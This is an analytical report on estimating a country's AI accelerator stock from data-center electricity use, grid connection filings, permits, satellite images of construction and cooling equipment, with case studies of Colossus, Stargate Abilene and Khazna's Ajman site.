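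On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed an annual national survey, Form EIA-872, of every data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 respondents and plans to start in 2027 by collecting data for 2026. The notice doesn't say whether companies would have to respond. One megawatt of IT capacity can power about 690 H100s, so if owners respond, the survey should cover even the 5,000-chip clusters a state might use to divide up a large stock. EIA would publish only aggregates, so other governments would get a measured E for the country but nothing for individual sites.

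Two further US measures could add detail. A bill before Congress in November 2026 would direct EIA to measure data centers' electricity use explicitly. Federal regulators have approved a proposal for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). A 50 MW site could run nearly 29,000 H100s at a PUE of 1.2, so the register would miss clusters of 5,000.

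The EU has required data centers to disclose their energy use since 2024, as devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power* notes. The rule applies to sites with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, half of EIA's proposed threshold. In principle, this gives EU governments measured energy use (E) well before the United States has it, though the total omits anything operators don't report.

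### Power that bypasses the utility

Utility records miss electricity that a data center generates for itself. In an extreme case, xAI's second large site, Colossus 2, had no utility power in May 2026, according to *Colossus 1 & 2* by Cleanview, a research firm that tracks energy projects. An estimate based only on utility records would have missed all of the site's chips. Cleanview counted about 59 gas turbines there in satellite images and put their combined capacity at 1.3 GW.

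Cleanview reports roughly 550,000 GB200 and GB300 GPUs at Colossus 2. At 2.09 kilowatts per chip and a PUE of 1.2, 1.3 GW of turbines could run about 518,000 at full load with every turbine working. A site without a grid connection normally needs spare turbines, and the IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power requires 30% to 70% more capacity than the load. With that margin, 1.3 GW would support only 305,000 to 399,000 chips. xAI may have been operating with almost no reserve, or many of the chips may have been idle, lightly loaded or not yet installed, but the turbine count isn't enough to determine which.

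On-site power can also make a utility's records misleading at a site with a grid connection. Cleanview reports that xAI removed temporary turbines at the first Colossus as the grid supply grew. The utility would have recorded a large increase in load, but part of that increase came from existing chips that had switched from turbine power to the grid.

It is unclear how common this will become. The advocacy group Better Data Center Project counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers in *How AI is powered* (2026), and expects on-site gas to supply about a quarter of the power that Anthropic has contracted at specific US sites. A Cleanview study found that a third of planned data centers would generate power behind the meter, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. However, developers build far less than they plan. The IEA found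 land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the US on-site gas projects it tracks by satellite, and it expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity worldwide by 2030.

Berkeley Lab's reference case for 2030 is equivalent to an average U.S. data-center load of 74 GW. If most of the IEA's 15 to 27 GW were in the United States, and a third of it were reserve, utility sales could exclude roughly 13% to 24% of the country's data-center electricity.

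Fuel records can supply much of the missing data. Running 1.3 GW of simple gas turbines, which turn about 35% of the fuel's energy into electricity, takes roughly 300 million cubic feet of gas a day. A gas supplier meters and bills for deliveries of that size. The analyst multiplies the energy in the delivered gas by the turbines' efficiency to get the electricity generated, then adds any grid supply to get E.

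Average power can also be estimated from carbon dioxide emissions if the analyst knows the type of plant. A million tons a year corresponds to an average of about 220 MW from simple turbines at 35% efficiency, or nearly 350 MW from a combined-cycle plant, which reaches about 55% by using the exhaust heat to generate more electricity. Better Data Center Project found that simple turbines and engines make up 80% of the on-site generating capacity for Anthropic's data centers, so the lower figure is the better default for such sites.

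Permit records may not cover the turbines that are running. Mississippi's environmental regulator permitted 41 permanent generators for Colossus 2 in March 2026, with a combined capacity of about 1.2 GW, but xAI had installed none of them by mid-May. All the power came from trailer-mounted turbines, which the regulator exempts from permits for up to a year, so the permits listed none of the machines in use. Groups suing over the site in April believed there were 33 trailer-mounted turbines. The regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 a few weeks later. Some of the difference was due to newly arrived turbines.

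### The Urals control room

American intelligence faced a harder version of this problem in the 1950s, because the Soviet Union kept the Urals' power supply secret. A plant there, at Verkh Neyvinsk, enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, whose output is proportional to the electricity it uses. Henry Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* (1967), an account from inside the CIA, describes how his colleague Charles Reeves estimated the plant's electricity use from a photograph in a Soviet magazine.

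The magazine *Ogonyok* had printed a picture of the control room in Sverdlovsk that managed the Urals grid. One wall held a diagram of power stations, transmission lines and substations. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the picture cut off part of the board. Reeves, who had once run the Boston area's grid from a similar room, recognized a hydroelectric station because the layout of its lines matched a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. He then used that station to identify its neighbors one by one.

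Reeves used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, reports from visiting delegations and returned prisoners of war, and photographs from reconnaissance balloons. A Soviet book on the region's power industry mentioned a 102-mile power line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk." Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and found that the distance led to Verkh Neyvinsk instead. He concluded that seven lines at 110 kilovolts and three at 220 supplied the complex there.

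In April 1959, Reeves estimated the power supply to the uranium plant at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site that July, and detailed study of the images indicated that his estimate was only about 10% too high. He had also been largely right about the substations there and at Nizhnyaya Tura. He hadn't known whether certain dots on the board stood for switches or transformers, so he had calculated the power from lines and generating stations. The photographs justified this choice by showing that the dots were switches, which would have been useless for estimating power.

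The 10% error is a comparison between two estimates, because the figure used as the check came from interpreting photographs. Clouds hid the plutonium complex at Kyshtym, so Reeves's estimate of 150 MW plus or minus 30% for that site went unchecked. Even so, a 10% error is impressive for an estimate made from a censored picture, and it is smaller than the errors in some modern estimates for data centers that their owners publicize.

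Reeves had two advantages that an analyst of AI chips would lack. The CIA already knew what the Verkh Neyvinsk plant did, and uranium enrichment used most of its power, so the equivalent of s was close to 1. At Nizhnyaya Tura, he estimated a load of up to 100 MW for a complex whose purpose nobody in the CIA had identified. The CIA learned that the complex made and stored nuclear weapons only from the U-2 photographs.

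## Grid connection filings and construction permits

Consumption records begin only when a site starts to draw power. Its developer has to apply for a grid connection years earlier and usually needs local permits before construction. These documents can provide the facility power figure for the capacity route, sometimes before the building exists, but developers ask for far more power than they end up using.

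### From request to connection

The Virginia utility Dominion Energy takes data-center customers through three contracts. Blackwell (2026), who directs its data-center practice, describes them in a letter to PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States. Under the first contract, a developer that controls a site and has an engineered plan for it puts down $250,000 for a study. Over 9 to 12 months, Dominion's engineers work out what equipment the site needs, what it will cost and when power could arrive. The developer can still withdraw after the study. If it signs the second contract, which covers construction, Dominion reserves capacity for the developer, who must repay Dominion's spending if the project is canceled. The third contract, the electric service agreement, sets the contracted capacity and lets Dominion install a meter.

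| Data centers at Dominion | Power |
|---|---|
| Study contract signed (July 2025) | 30.1 GW |
| Construction contract signed (July 2025) | 7.1 GW |
| Electric service agreement signed (July 2025) | 9.8 GW |
| Peak demand in 2025 | 4 GW |

The contracts total 47 GW, nearly 12 times the peak demand. Even the service agreements are about two and a half times what the customers drew. Dominion expects demand to reach only 16.6 GW by 2046.

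Requests in Texas are even less reliable because joining the queue has required so little. An energy trade group's director says in ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* that a company only had to fill out an information form. ERCOT (2026), which runs most of the Texas grid, counted 445.8 GW of requests from large loads in April 2026, more than five times its highest system-wide load that June. Developers had submitted no studies for 321 GW of those requests. ERCOT was reviewing 93.7 GW, and another 22 GW had met its study requirements. It had approved only 9.1 GW to switch on.

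At a peak PUE of 1.2, the 445.8 GW of grid connection requests could run about 256 million H100s. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. The requests grew to about 474 GW by August, according to Octus.

Approved capacity is a much better guide. In June 2026, ERCOT had approved 8,926 MW, and the highest readings of the individual loads that month added up to 3,966 MW, or 44% of the approved total. The equivalent figure for Dominion's service agreements is 41%. Multiplying approved capacity by about 0.4 therefore gives a rough estimate of a region's peak demand. However, the Texas total includes large loads other than data centers, and AI sites may fill faster than average.

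Blackwell (2025), in *Data Center Forecasting*, explains why the gap persists after customers sign. Colocation companies compete for the same tenants, so several may reserve power for business that only one of them will win. Cloud companies also typically take three to five years to reach full load, and colocation companies typically take five to seven. A colocation site that contracted for 300 MW and filled evenly over six years would draw only about 100 MW at the end of its second year.

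Blackwell also gives the industry's load factor as about 90%, but load factor is not the same as u. Utilities calculate load factor by dividing average demand by peak demand, whereas u is average demand divided by the equipment's rated power. A half-empty site whose servers never exceed 60% of their rating can still have a load factor of 90%.

### What the filings disclose

Texas is tightening its rules to remove what the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) calls "phantom" load. Under a proposed rule that Mondaq describes, developers of sites above 75 MW would have to prove they control the land, pay at least $100,000 for a study and put up security for each megawatt. They would also have to disclose backup generation and any "substantially similar" requests elsewhere, which would expose duplicates. These requirements would not apply to sites below 75 MW, which is enough to power about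 43,000 H100s at a peak PUE of 1.2.

Little of this information would reach outsiders. The House committee's version of the underlying bill, published by the Texas Legislature, let developers anonymize sensitive details of duplicate requests and barred utilities from sharing those details with anyone except the regulator and ERCOT. The public record of the Texas queue consists of slide decks with aggregate megawatts, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*. One of ERCOT's vice presidents told its board that even ERCOT often knows little about a request at the earliest stage (New Project Media, *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*).

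In August 2026, the Texas governor ordered an audit of every data-center request for a grid connection. Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that developers could lose access to the grid if they don't disclose their ownership, finances and water use. According to Utility Dive, ERCOT plans to send questionnaires to the projects that had provisionally qualified for its first group study, with a report due on December 10. The audit should give Texas a much more accurate list of proposed data centers than any outsider has.

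There is no equivalent national list. FERC, the federal regulator of interstate transmission, generally defines a large load as one above 20 MW, enough to power about 11,500 H100s. In June 2026, it issued orders for individual regions instead of a nationwide rule, according to the American Action Forum. Utility Dive notes that sites with no grid connection would generally fall outside ERCOT's process. This gap is growing, since Epoch AI finds that at least three of OpenAI's seven planned US Stargate sites will use on-site gas to avoid waiting for a connection.

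### Local permits

Local and state permits are often more useful than the grid connection queue because they describe individual sites. Data centers normally need an air permit because their diesel backup generators pollute the air, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. It may also include blueprints, the address and the number of buildings. Virginia has a public page of air permits for data centers, and Texas and California have searchable archives, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*.

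The main obstacle is finding the right file, which may not be under the company's name. Cleanview found 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas under the name Longhorn Data Center, and Meta has used a holding company called Wildcat LLC. The power plant may also be in another state. An xAI affiliate called MZX Tech bought a former power-plant site in Mississippi to supply Colossus 2, across the border in Tennessee.

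Building filings can help estimate when a data center will start operating. Texas publishes each building's expected completion date, and for one planned Stargate campus, Epoch AI adds six months for commissioning before it counts a building as operational. Water-related permits can be used to estimate heat load. A permit document for Google's Omaha site lists one building's cooling tower capacity as 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW of heat by standard industry conversions.

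Epoch AI also uses tax agreements, such as the one for Crusoe's Goodnight data center in Texas. If an agreement states the total investment, including chips, that figure can be used as a rough check on capacity. Epoch AI's cost model assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so an investment of $3.8 billion would imply about 100 MW.

The costs in building filings don't work for estimating accelerator capacity because they omit the servers and much of the other equipment. For the first building at Stargate Abilene, Lockwood lists $292 million for construction and $140 million for tenant improvements. Dividing the total by Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt would give 11 MW, about a ninth of the building's actual IT capacity.

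### Generator capacity as a ceiling

If a site's generators can carry its full load during an outage, their combined rating is an upper limit on facility power. For example, if an air permit lists 40 diesel generators of 3 MW each, the site can draw at most 120 MW, enough for about 69,000 H100s at a peak PUE of 1.2. If five of the generators are spares, the limit falls to 105 MW, enough for about 60,000 H100s.

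The method fails if the operator leaves part of the load without backup. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. At Stargate Abilene, the developer Crusoe applied in January 2025 to build a 360.5 MW gas plant, which Lockwood describes as backup. The finished campus needs about 1.2 GW. Anyone who took the plant's capacity as the campus's maximum power would conclude that the campus could run at most 123,000 B200s, although its eight buildings have room for about 400,000.

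The plant was large enough for the two buildings that Crusoe was constructing when it applied, so the filing would have misled only someone who assumed it also covered the six later buildings. It is also unclear whether the plant is a "backup", because Cleanview describes a hybrid approach in which it supplements the grid. If so, its capacity should be added to that of the grid connection, which raises the ceiling to about 1.56 GW.

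Sites with partial backup may become more common. An operator can restart a training run from its last saved state after an outage, so the outage delays the run but doesn't drive away customers. Batteries can also replace some of the generators, and they need no air permit because they burn nothing. The first Colossus has 150 MW of batteries, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*. The Texas regulator's summary of its new rules mentions disclosure only of backup that can serve at least half of a site's demand. The gas plant at Abilene covers about 30%, which is below that threshold.

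### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

Epoch AI had six figures for the facility power of each building at Abilene, some from direct reports of power capacity and others from its models of cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. At a peak PUE of 1.4 and 2.09 kilowatts per B200, the range corresponds to 48,000 to 65,000 chips per building, and 147 MW corresponds to about 50,000.

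Other public figures for the campus give nearly the same value. Crusoe disclosed that each building would have 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs (the family that includes the B200), which implies 104 MW of IT power. It also reported 103 MW directly, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors in September 2026 that six buildings provided 618 MW, or 103 MW each. Multiplying these figures by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 144 to 146 MW of facility power per building. The two substations, rated at 200 MW and 1 GW, allow 150 MW per building.

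This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Crusoe supplied both the chip count and the power figure, and Oracle may have just multiplied Crusoe's number by six. Crusoe presumably sized the grid connection from the same design. The estimates that start from IT power all assume the same PUE, so if the true value were 1.25, they would be 12% too high.

A simple formula shows the effect. Suppose each of n estimates has a typical error σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation ρ. The typical error of their average is then

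σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

The average of six independent estimates that are each off by 20% is off by about 8%. If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.5, the average is off by 15%, which is slightly worse than averaging two independent estimates. Adding more estimates with the same correlation would not bring the error below 14%.

Sources that partly depend on each other can still expose mistakes, such as confusing IT power with facility power. They also make deception harder, because a developer that understated its load to every authority would risk getting too small a grid connection. A match between a company's filings and the cooling equipment in a photograph is stronger evidence than a match between two of its filings.

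None of the six estimates could show how many buildings were running. Epoch AI had counted Buildings 3 and 4 as operational from April 1, 2026, and a regulatory filing had given a completion date for Building 4 before then. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that an Oracle post three weeks later implied only the first two buildings were in use. Epoch AI had overestimated the campus's operating capacity by a factor of two, even with the right power per building.

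### Turbines and substations at Colossus 1

At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, the filings lagged far behind the hardware. According to Data Center Dynamics, the site had 8 MW of grid power in 2024, and the city's utility, MLGW, planned to raise this to 50 MW while xAI paid for a new 150 MW substation. The 50 MW would run about 33,000 GPUs at the site's later average of 1.5 kW per GPU. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that the site had 100,000 GPUs by early September.

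Gas turbines made up the difference. In August 2024, a public records request to the county health department returned no air permits for the site. That month the Southern Environmental Law Center (2024), a group that opposes the project, wrote to the department that xAI had installed nearly 20 turbines totaling about 100 MW. Together with 50 MW from the grid, the turbines could have supplied 100,000 GPUs. An estimate based only on filings would have missed two thirds of those GPUs.

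xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. The aerial count of 35 came on April 9, as the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* recounts. The city's mayor said that only 15 were running, but thermal images taken on April 24 showed more than 30 in operation. The county approved the application in July. The 35 turbines could generate up to 421 MW, and the 15 in the permit 247 MW, according to De Chant (2025), in *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center*.

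Counting every turbine would not have produced an accurate chip count either. By May 2025, MLGW was supplying 150 MW (MLGW, 2025). Adding the turbines' full 421 MW gives 571 MW, enough for about 380,000 GPUs, but the site had around 200,000. Some of the turbine capacity was spare, and some was about to become redundant. The Daily Memphian's *From partial records to massive bills* describes xAI's electricity bills, which show its grid use climbing in April as the new substation took over.

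Estimates from the grid filings became more accurate as the grid connection caught up. The Federation of American Scientists had inferred that the second substation, then under construction, would supply about another 150 MW, because it looked roughly as large as the first from above. That would bring the total to 300 MW, the amount xAI had requested, which implies 200,000 GPUs. When Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site in May 2026, it put the number at more than 220,000, so the estimate was about 10% too low.

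Air permits could also become more complete. Fortune (2025) reported that Memphis officials had said an exemption let xAI run turbines for up to 364 days without a permit, and that the Southern Environmental Law Center disputed this. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in January 2026 that even temporary turbines need permits. Mississippi nevertheless let xAI rely on the state's one-year exemption for portable turbines. According to Scientific American, the resulting lawsuit depends on whether dozens of portable machines count as one stationary source. If the courts decide that they count as one source, operators will have to list such turbines before switching them on.

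### Outside the United States

Access to permits varies between local governments in the United States, and Epoch AI finds that it varies more across the world. It says a site's future is much harder to predict without permits, especially before construction begins. The Federation's study of Khazna's data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, relied on company announcements and satellite images instead. In October 2024, Khazna said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025, it said the first phase would be completed in December 2026. An analyst who believed the first announcement would have counted up to 100 MW of capacity in the country more than a year too early.

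A state that controls its own permit archive could also leave a secret site out of it, so a missing permit there would be weak evidence that no site exists. In Virginia, by contrast, a large data center with no air permit on file would be an anomaly worth investigating. Permits can therefore add sites to an estimate almost anywhere, but they can help rule out undeclared sites only where the authorities routinely publish permits and enforce the requirement to file.

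## Satellite images of construction

Satellites photograph building sites whether or not local authorities publish permits. Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so their images look like ordinary aerial photographs. These images work well for following construction at a known site but much less well for finding an unreported one.

### What each resolution shows

An image's resolution is the length of ground that one pixel covers. Three resolutions matter for data centers:

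| Pixel size | What an analyst can see | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Cleared land, new roads, large buildings and their roofs | Free from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites |
| 50 cm | Data halls, substations, rows of generators, cooling towers | Commercial; older images often free on Google Earth |
| 30 cm or finer | The number of fans on each cooling unit | Commercial |

Epoch AI measured cooling-tower fans 5.5 meters across at Google's Omaha site. Such a fan is about 18 pixels wide in an image with 30 cm pixels and 11 pixels wide at 50 cm, but it is smaller than a single pixel in Sentinel-2's 10 m images. Sentinel-2 can still show the construction of a building on a large site. Khazna's data center in Ajman, for example, has a footprint of 100,000 square meters, which covers 1,000 Sentinel-2 pixels.

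Low-resolution images are available about every three days, according to Epoch AI, though clouds obscure some. High-resolution images are sporadic. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, the Federation of American Scientists reports. At the lowest price, photographing all of China once would cost about $144 million, and the United Arab Emirates a little over $1 million. A government could afford that, but research groups generally buy images of particular sites and use free ones elsewhere.

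### Telling a data center from a warehouse

From above, data halls and warehouses both look like large, flat, pale roofs, so the Federation recommends looking around the edges of the building. If there are only trucks and loading areas, it is probably a warehouse. A data center usually has outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, and Epoch AI looks for these three features in combination.

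Cooling towers are blocks with a few large round fans on top, while air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small ones. Each chiller at Stargate Abilene has 24 fans. Backup generators are narrow rectangles in even rows along the building, and their lack of fans helps distinguish them from chillers. An American substation is an open gray slab holding transformers, steel frames and cables.

The substation is a less dependable sign outside the United States. Epoch AI notes that operators in China often enclose it in a rectangular building, though the cables coming out still reveal it. The Federation found that substations in the United Arab Emirates can also be indoors, probably to protect the equipment from the heat. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors in all countries. The halls also vary, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Meta's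 Prometheus site in Ohio combines conventional data centers with weatherproof tents.

Equipment near a data hall may also belong to someone else. The local utility has a power facility just northwest of Khazna's plot in Ajman, and anyone who assumed it served only the data center could badly overestimate the site's power. While looking for one of Meta's Ohio sites, Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft data centers in the same business park.

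All three features together are good evidence that a building is a data center, but not that it is used for AI. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centers from others, and they expect cooling to be the main way to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. In the capacity formula, images help estimate facility power and, during construction, occupancy, but the accelerator share has to come from other sources.

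### Dating new capacity

Builders clear the land, mark out the halls, lay foundations and put up a steel frame. They then add the roof and walls, install the cooling units and electrical plant, and commission the building by testing its systems and bringing them into service. Every stage except commissioning can leave traces visible in satellite images.

Land clearing is the easiest stage of construction to spot. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that clearing for Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia included the demolition of whole villages. Loss of vegetation can also be measured. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared, so an index that compares the two drops when plants are cleared, though it would be little use in a desert. *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* (Janosov) applies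 this index to Sentinel-2 images and controls for the season, since a field in winter can look much like a cleared one.

Satellite images of the foundations are useful because the roof soon hides the interior. The Federation suggests that an image from this stage might show how many rows of racks the builders have planned, which would give an estimate of capacity independent of the cooling plant.

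Epoch AI estimates when a building starts operating by adding 150 days to the date its roof was completed, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment still isn't there by then, Epoch AI waits until it sees some. The start of construction can be dated to within a week or two in clear weather, but 150 days is only a typical figure, so the estimated start of operation could easily be months off.

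Outsiders who see land being cleared for a data center usually have a year or more of warning before it operates. Sightline Climate, a data company, puts typical build times at 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Epoch AI found in late 2025 that large US sites in its database took or would take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW.

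A data center can have a finished shell but too few chillers to run at its planned capacity. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis compare satellite images of a New Jersey site with the schedule promised by DataOne, which built it for the cloud company Nebius. In March 2025, the plan was 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. The shell went up very quickly, but in September workers were installing only enough chillers on the roof for 25 MW. They were still installing the second batch on December 15. Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that about 25 MW was running, a quarter of the amount promised for year-end.

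Even that may have been too high, because they inferred the 25 MW from the chillers. *From land clearing to thermal signatures*, by the analytics company SynMax, later described a thermal drone survey of a 50 MW building in Vineland, probably the same one given its size and reported start date. Cooling units were in place across the roof, but all of them were cold. An installed chiller shows only that part of a building could run at full load, though a missing one is good evidence that it isn't doing so.

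Missing chillers can indicate a delay well before a company admits to it. Core Scientific had told investors it would deliver 250 MW to the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2025. An image from October 29 showed several buildings at its campus in Denton, Texas, without any chillers. That left two months to install them, and the same work had taken longer in New Jersey.

### Khazna's data center in Ajman

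The Federation used only free satellite images to follow one building in the United Arab Emirates from bare ground to roof, and compared each stage with Khazna's announcements. If the planned 100 MW is IT power, the building could hold about 48,000 B200s.

| Date | Announcement or image |
|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Image: two fenced construction yards and some storage units |
| October 14, 2024 | Sentinel-2 image: the outline of the site and a dark line across the ground |
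| October 15, 2024 | Khazna: work has begun; the site will operate by the third quarter of 2025 |
| November 16, 2024 | Sharper image: the dark line is the start of a paved road |
| April 3, 2025 | Image: foundations unfinished, with bare ground to the east |
| April 21, 2025 | Khazna: steel structures complete; first phase due in December 2026 |
| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | Images: what look like concrete slabs going down over the foundation layer |
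| August 22, 2025 | Image: steel nearing completion, but not at the eastern end |
| November 13, 2025 | Sentinel-2 image: roof well advanced |

Khazna was right that work had begun, as the free 10 m image from the day before the announcement shows. Its claim about the steel was wrong, at least on any ordinary reading. The April 3 image isn't enough to show this, because it was taken 18 days before the announcement, but the May and June images show foundation work still under way. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." If it meant the frame, the announcement was at least four months early.

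Khazna's original start date was implausible when announced because it was less than a year away, and data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. By April 2025, an analyst using only free satellite images could have ruled out operation by September. The revised date of December 2026 fits the images much better.

If the roof had been complete on November 13, 2025, Epoch AI's rule of adding 150 days would put first operation in mid-April 2026, eight months before the company's own target. That date would have been too early unless the analyst also checked for cooling and power equipment. A national estimate could reasonably count none of the 100 MW before April 2026 and treat anything between then and December as uncertain.

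### How late are data centers in general?

Estimates of how many sites besides Ajman are behind schedule vary. Sightline Climate reported in February 2026 that as many as half of the world's data-center projects due that year could face delays, and that up to 11 GW of the capacity showed no sign of construction. Two months later, Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* covered a Financial Times investigation based on SynMax's satellite data, which found that major US projects were likely to miss their deadlines by more than three months. The companies denied this.

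Knuhtsen and colleagues think the alarm over Sightline's figures is misplaced. Sightline had counted about 5 GW under construction in the United States, out of roughly 12 GW due in 2026. Using a model trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images, SemiAnalysis finds more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest hyperscalers alone. The company sells access to this model, so outsiders can't easily check the number. But it argues persuasively that lists of announcements contain many speculative projects that were never going to open in 2026. One developer advertised a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due that year, but satellite images show no physical progress.

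Projects that don't exist are a larger problem for chip counts than late ones, but lateness still matters. If a country planned to add 10 GW a year at a steady rate and 40% of it arrived three months late, an analyst who trusted the schedule would overcount capacity by 1 GW at any given time. That is enough power for about 400,000 B200s at a peak PUE of 1.2.

### Finding sites that nobody has reported

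So far the analyst has known where the data center is, and most published work with satellite images also starts from known locations. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), for instance, began with addresses from commercial databases and used aerial images to check that each one fell on a building that could plausibly be a very large data center.

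Epoch AI's searches also tend to begin with text. After the New York Times mentioned Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county and found the exact location, a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched a known Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI warns that it can miss obscure sites, and that those under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. The Federation doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centers from images alone, because the buildings may look too generic.

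A test by Joshua Clymer gives some grounds for optimism. Clymer built a classifier, a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in the sample above 10 MW but missed all four sites below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

The sample is too small to support a firm threshold. A program that finds nearly half of all small sites could still miss four out of four by chance. Finding all of 20 large sites, for example, would not rule out a true miss rate of up to 14%. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could begin to fail anywhere in that range, or above it at sites of an unfamiliar design.

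A national search would also need very few false alarms. If a country had a million buildings of roughly the right size and the program wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to rule out 10,000 ordinary buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain why small sites are harder by comparing their cooling equipment with what ordinary American buildings have:

| Facility, by their estimate | Usual cooling | Ordinary US commercial buildings with similar equipment |
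|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e, 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 square meters, 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 H100e, 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 H100e, 100 kW | Small packaged units | Packaged units: 43% of buildings |

Small data centers are hard to identify in satellite images by their cooling equipment. At 100 kW, the whole facility fits inside a 12-meter shipping container, and its cooling units look like any other air conditioning. At 1 MW, the chillers could belong to a hospital or a hotel. A 10 MW facility can fit into about 2,000 square meters, where a bank of cooling towers would look out of place. Even then, cooling towers alone may not be enough to identify it, because if 3% of smaller buildings have one, that is still 30,000 in every million. An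 analyst would also need to look at the size of the cooling plant, the generators and the substation.

They conclude that facilities of 10,000 H100e are mostly detectable and that detection weakens sharply below this. How many H100e a megawatt can power depends on the chip. A 10 MW site with H100s falls well short of 10,000 H100e, but at a peak PUE of 1.2 it can run about 4,000 B200s, or roughly 10,000 H100e. If 10 MW remains the practical limit of detection, each more efficient generation of chips will let a state run more computing at a site below that limit. The 5,000-chip clusters that Scher and Thiergart worry about would need about 8.7 MW each with H100s, so they are already just below 10 MW.

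Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they don't rule out that a state trying to hide its chips could have undetected facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

Comparing old and new images could shorten the list of suspect sites. A state can't alter the archives that foreign satellite operators hold, and a large building that looks the same as it did ten years ago is less likely to house a new AI data center. But smaller clusters can be installed in existing buildings, without any land clearing or foundation work for satellites to photograph. Baker and colleagues therefore consider satellite images most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

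## Estimating power from cooling equipment

A satellite image sharp enough to show individual fans can provide a power estimate as well as a construction date. The cooling plant has to remove heat as fast as the computers produce it, so its capacity limits the IT power a site can sustain, however much electricity the substation or turbines can deliver. If the equipment in a building gives off 100 MW and the plant can remove only 80 MW, the other 20 MW would warm 1,000 cubic meters of cooling water by about 17°C in an hour, and the chips would have to slow down or shut off. In the capacity formula, an estimate based on cooling replaces facility power divided by peak PUE.

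### Four kinds of equipment

| Equipment | How it removes heat | From above |
|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | A compressor drives a refrigerant circuit, and fans blow outside air over the hot coils | Long boxes, each with many small fans |
| Cooling tower | Warm water runs down through moving air, and some of it evaporates | Blocks with a few large fans, sometimes with a plume of vapor |
| Dry cooler | Warm liquid flows through finned tubes, and fans blow outside air across them | Arrays of fans, often large ones |
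| Air-cooled condenser | Like a dry cooler, but a hot vapor condenses to liquid inside the tubes | Much like a dry cooler |

Cooling towers remove far more heat per fan than dry coolers. A cubic meter of air carries off about 12 kilojoules when a dry cooler warms it by 10°C, but it can carry off several times as much when water evaporates into it. An analyst who mistakes one for the other will therefore greatly misestimate cooling capacity from the number of fans.

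Indoor water-cooled chillers pass their heat to cooling towers outside, so an analyst can still estimate that heat by counting the towers. Adding the capacity of indoor chillers listed in a permit to that of the towers would count the same heat twice.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI has published the most detailed method for turning these images into megawatts. Its analysts identify the type of equipment, then count the units and the fans on each. They estimate the capacity of one unit with a regression, a formula fitted to data, which they based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The inputs include the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. The rest is arithmetic:

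IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

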